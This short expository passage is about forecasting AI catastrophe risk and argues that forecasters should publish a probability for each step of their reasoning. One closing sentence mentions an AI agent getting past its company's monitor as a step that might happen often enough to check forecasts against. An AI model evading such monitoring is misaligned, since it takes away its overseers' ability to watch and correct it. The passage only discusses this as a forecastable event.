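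Poor forecasts of AI capability can still matter if estimates of harm were based on them. Suppose one forecaster put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.4 percent because she saw a 4 percent chance of sufficiently powerful AI and a 10 percent chance of disaster if it arrived. If such AI does arrive, she should raise her estimate to 10 percent. Another forecaster who also said 0.4 percent, but because he expected powerful AI and trusted the safeguards, has no reason to change his estimate. Readers can't tell from the 0.4 percent alone which reasoning a forecaster used, so forecasters would have to publish a probability for each step. Some steps, such as an AI agent getting past its company's monitor, may happen often enough to check the forecasts against, if companies report them.
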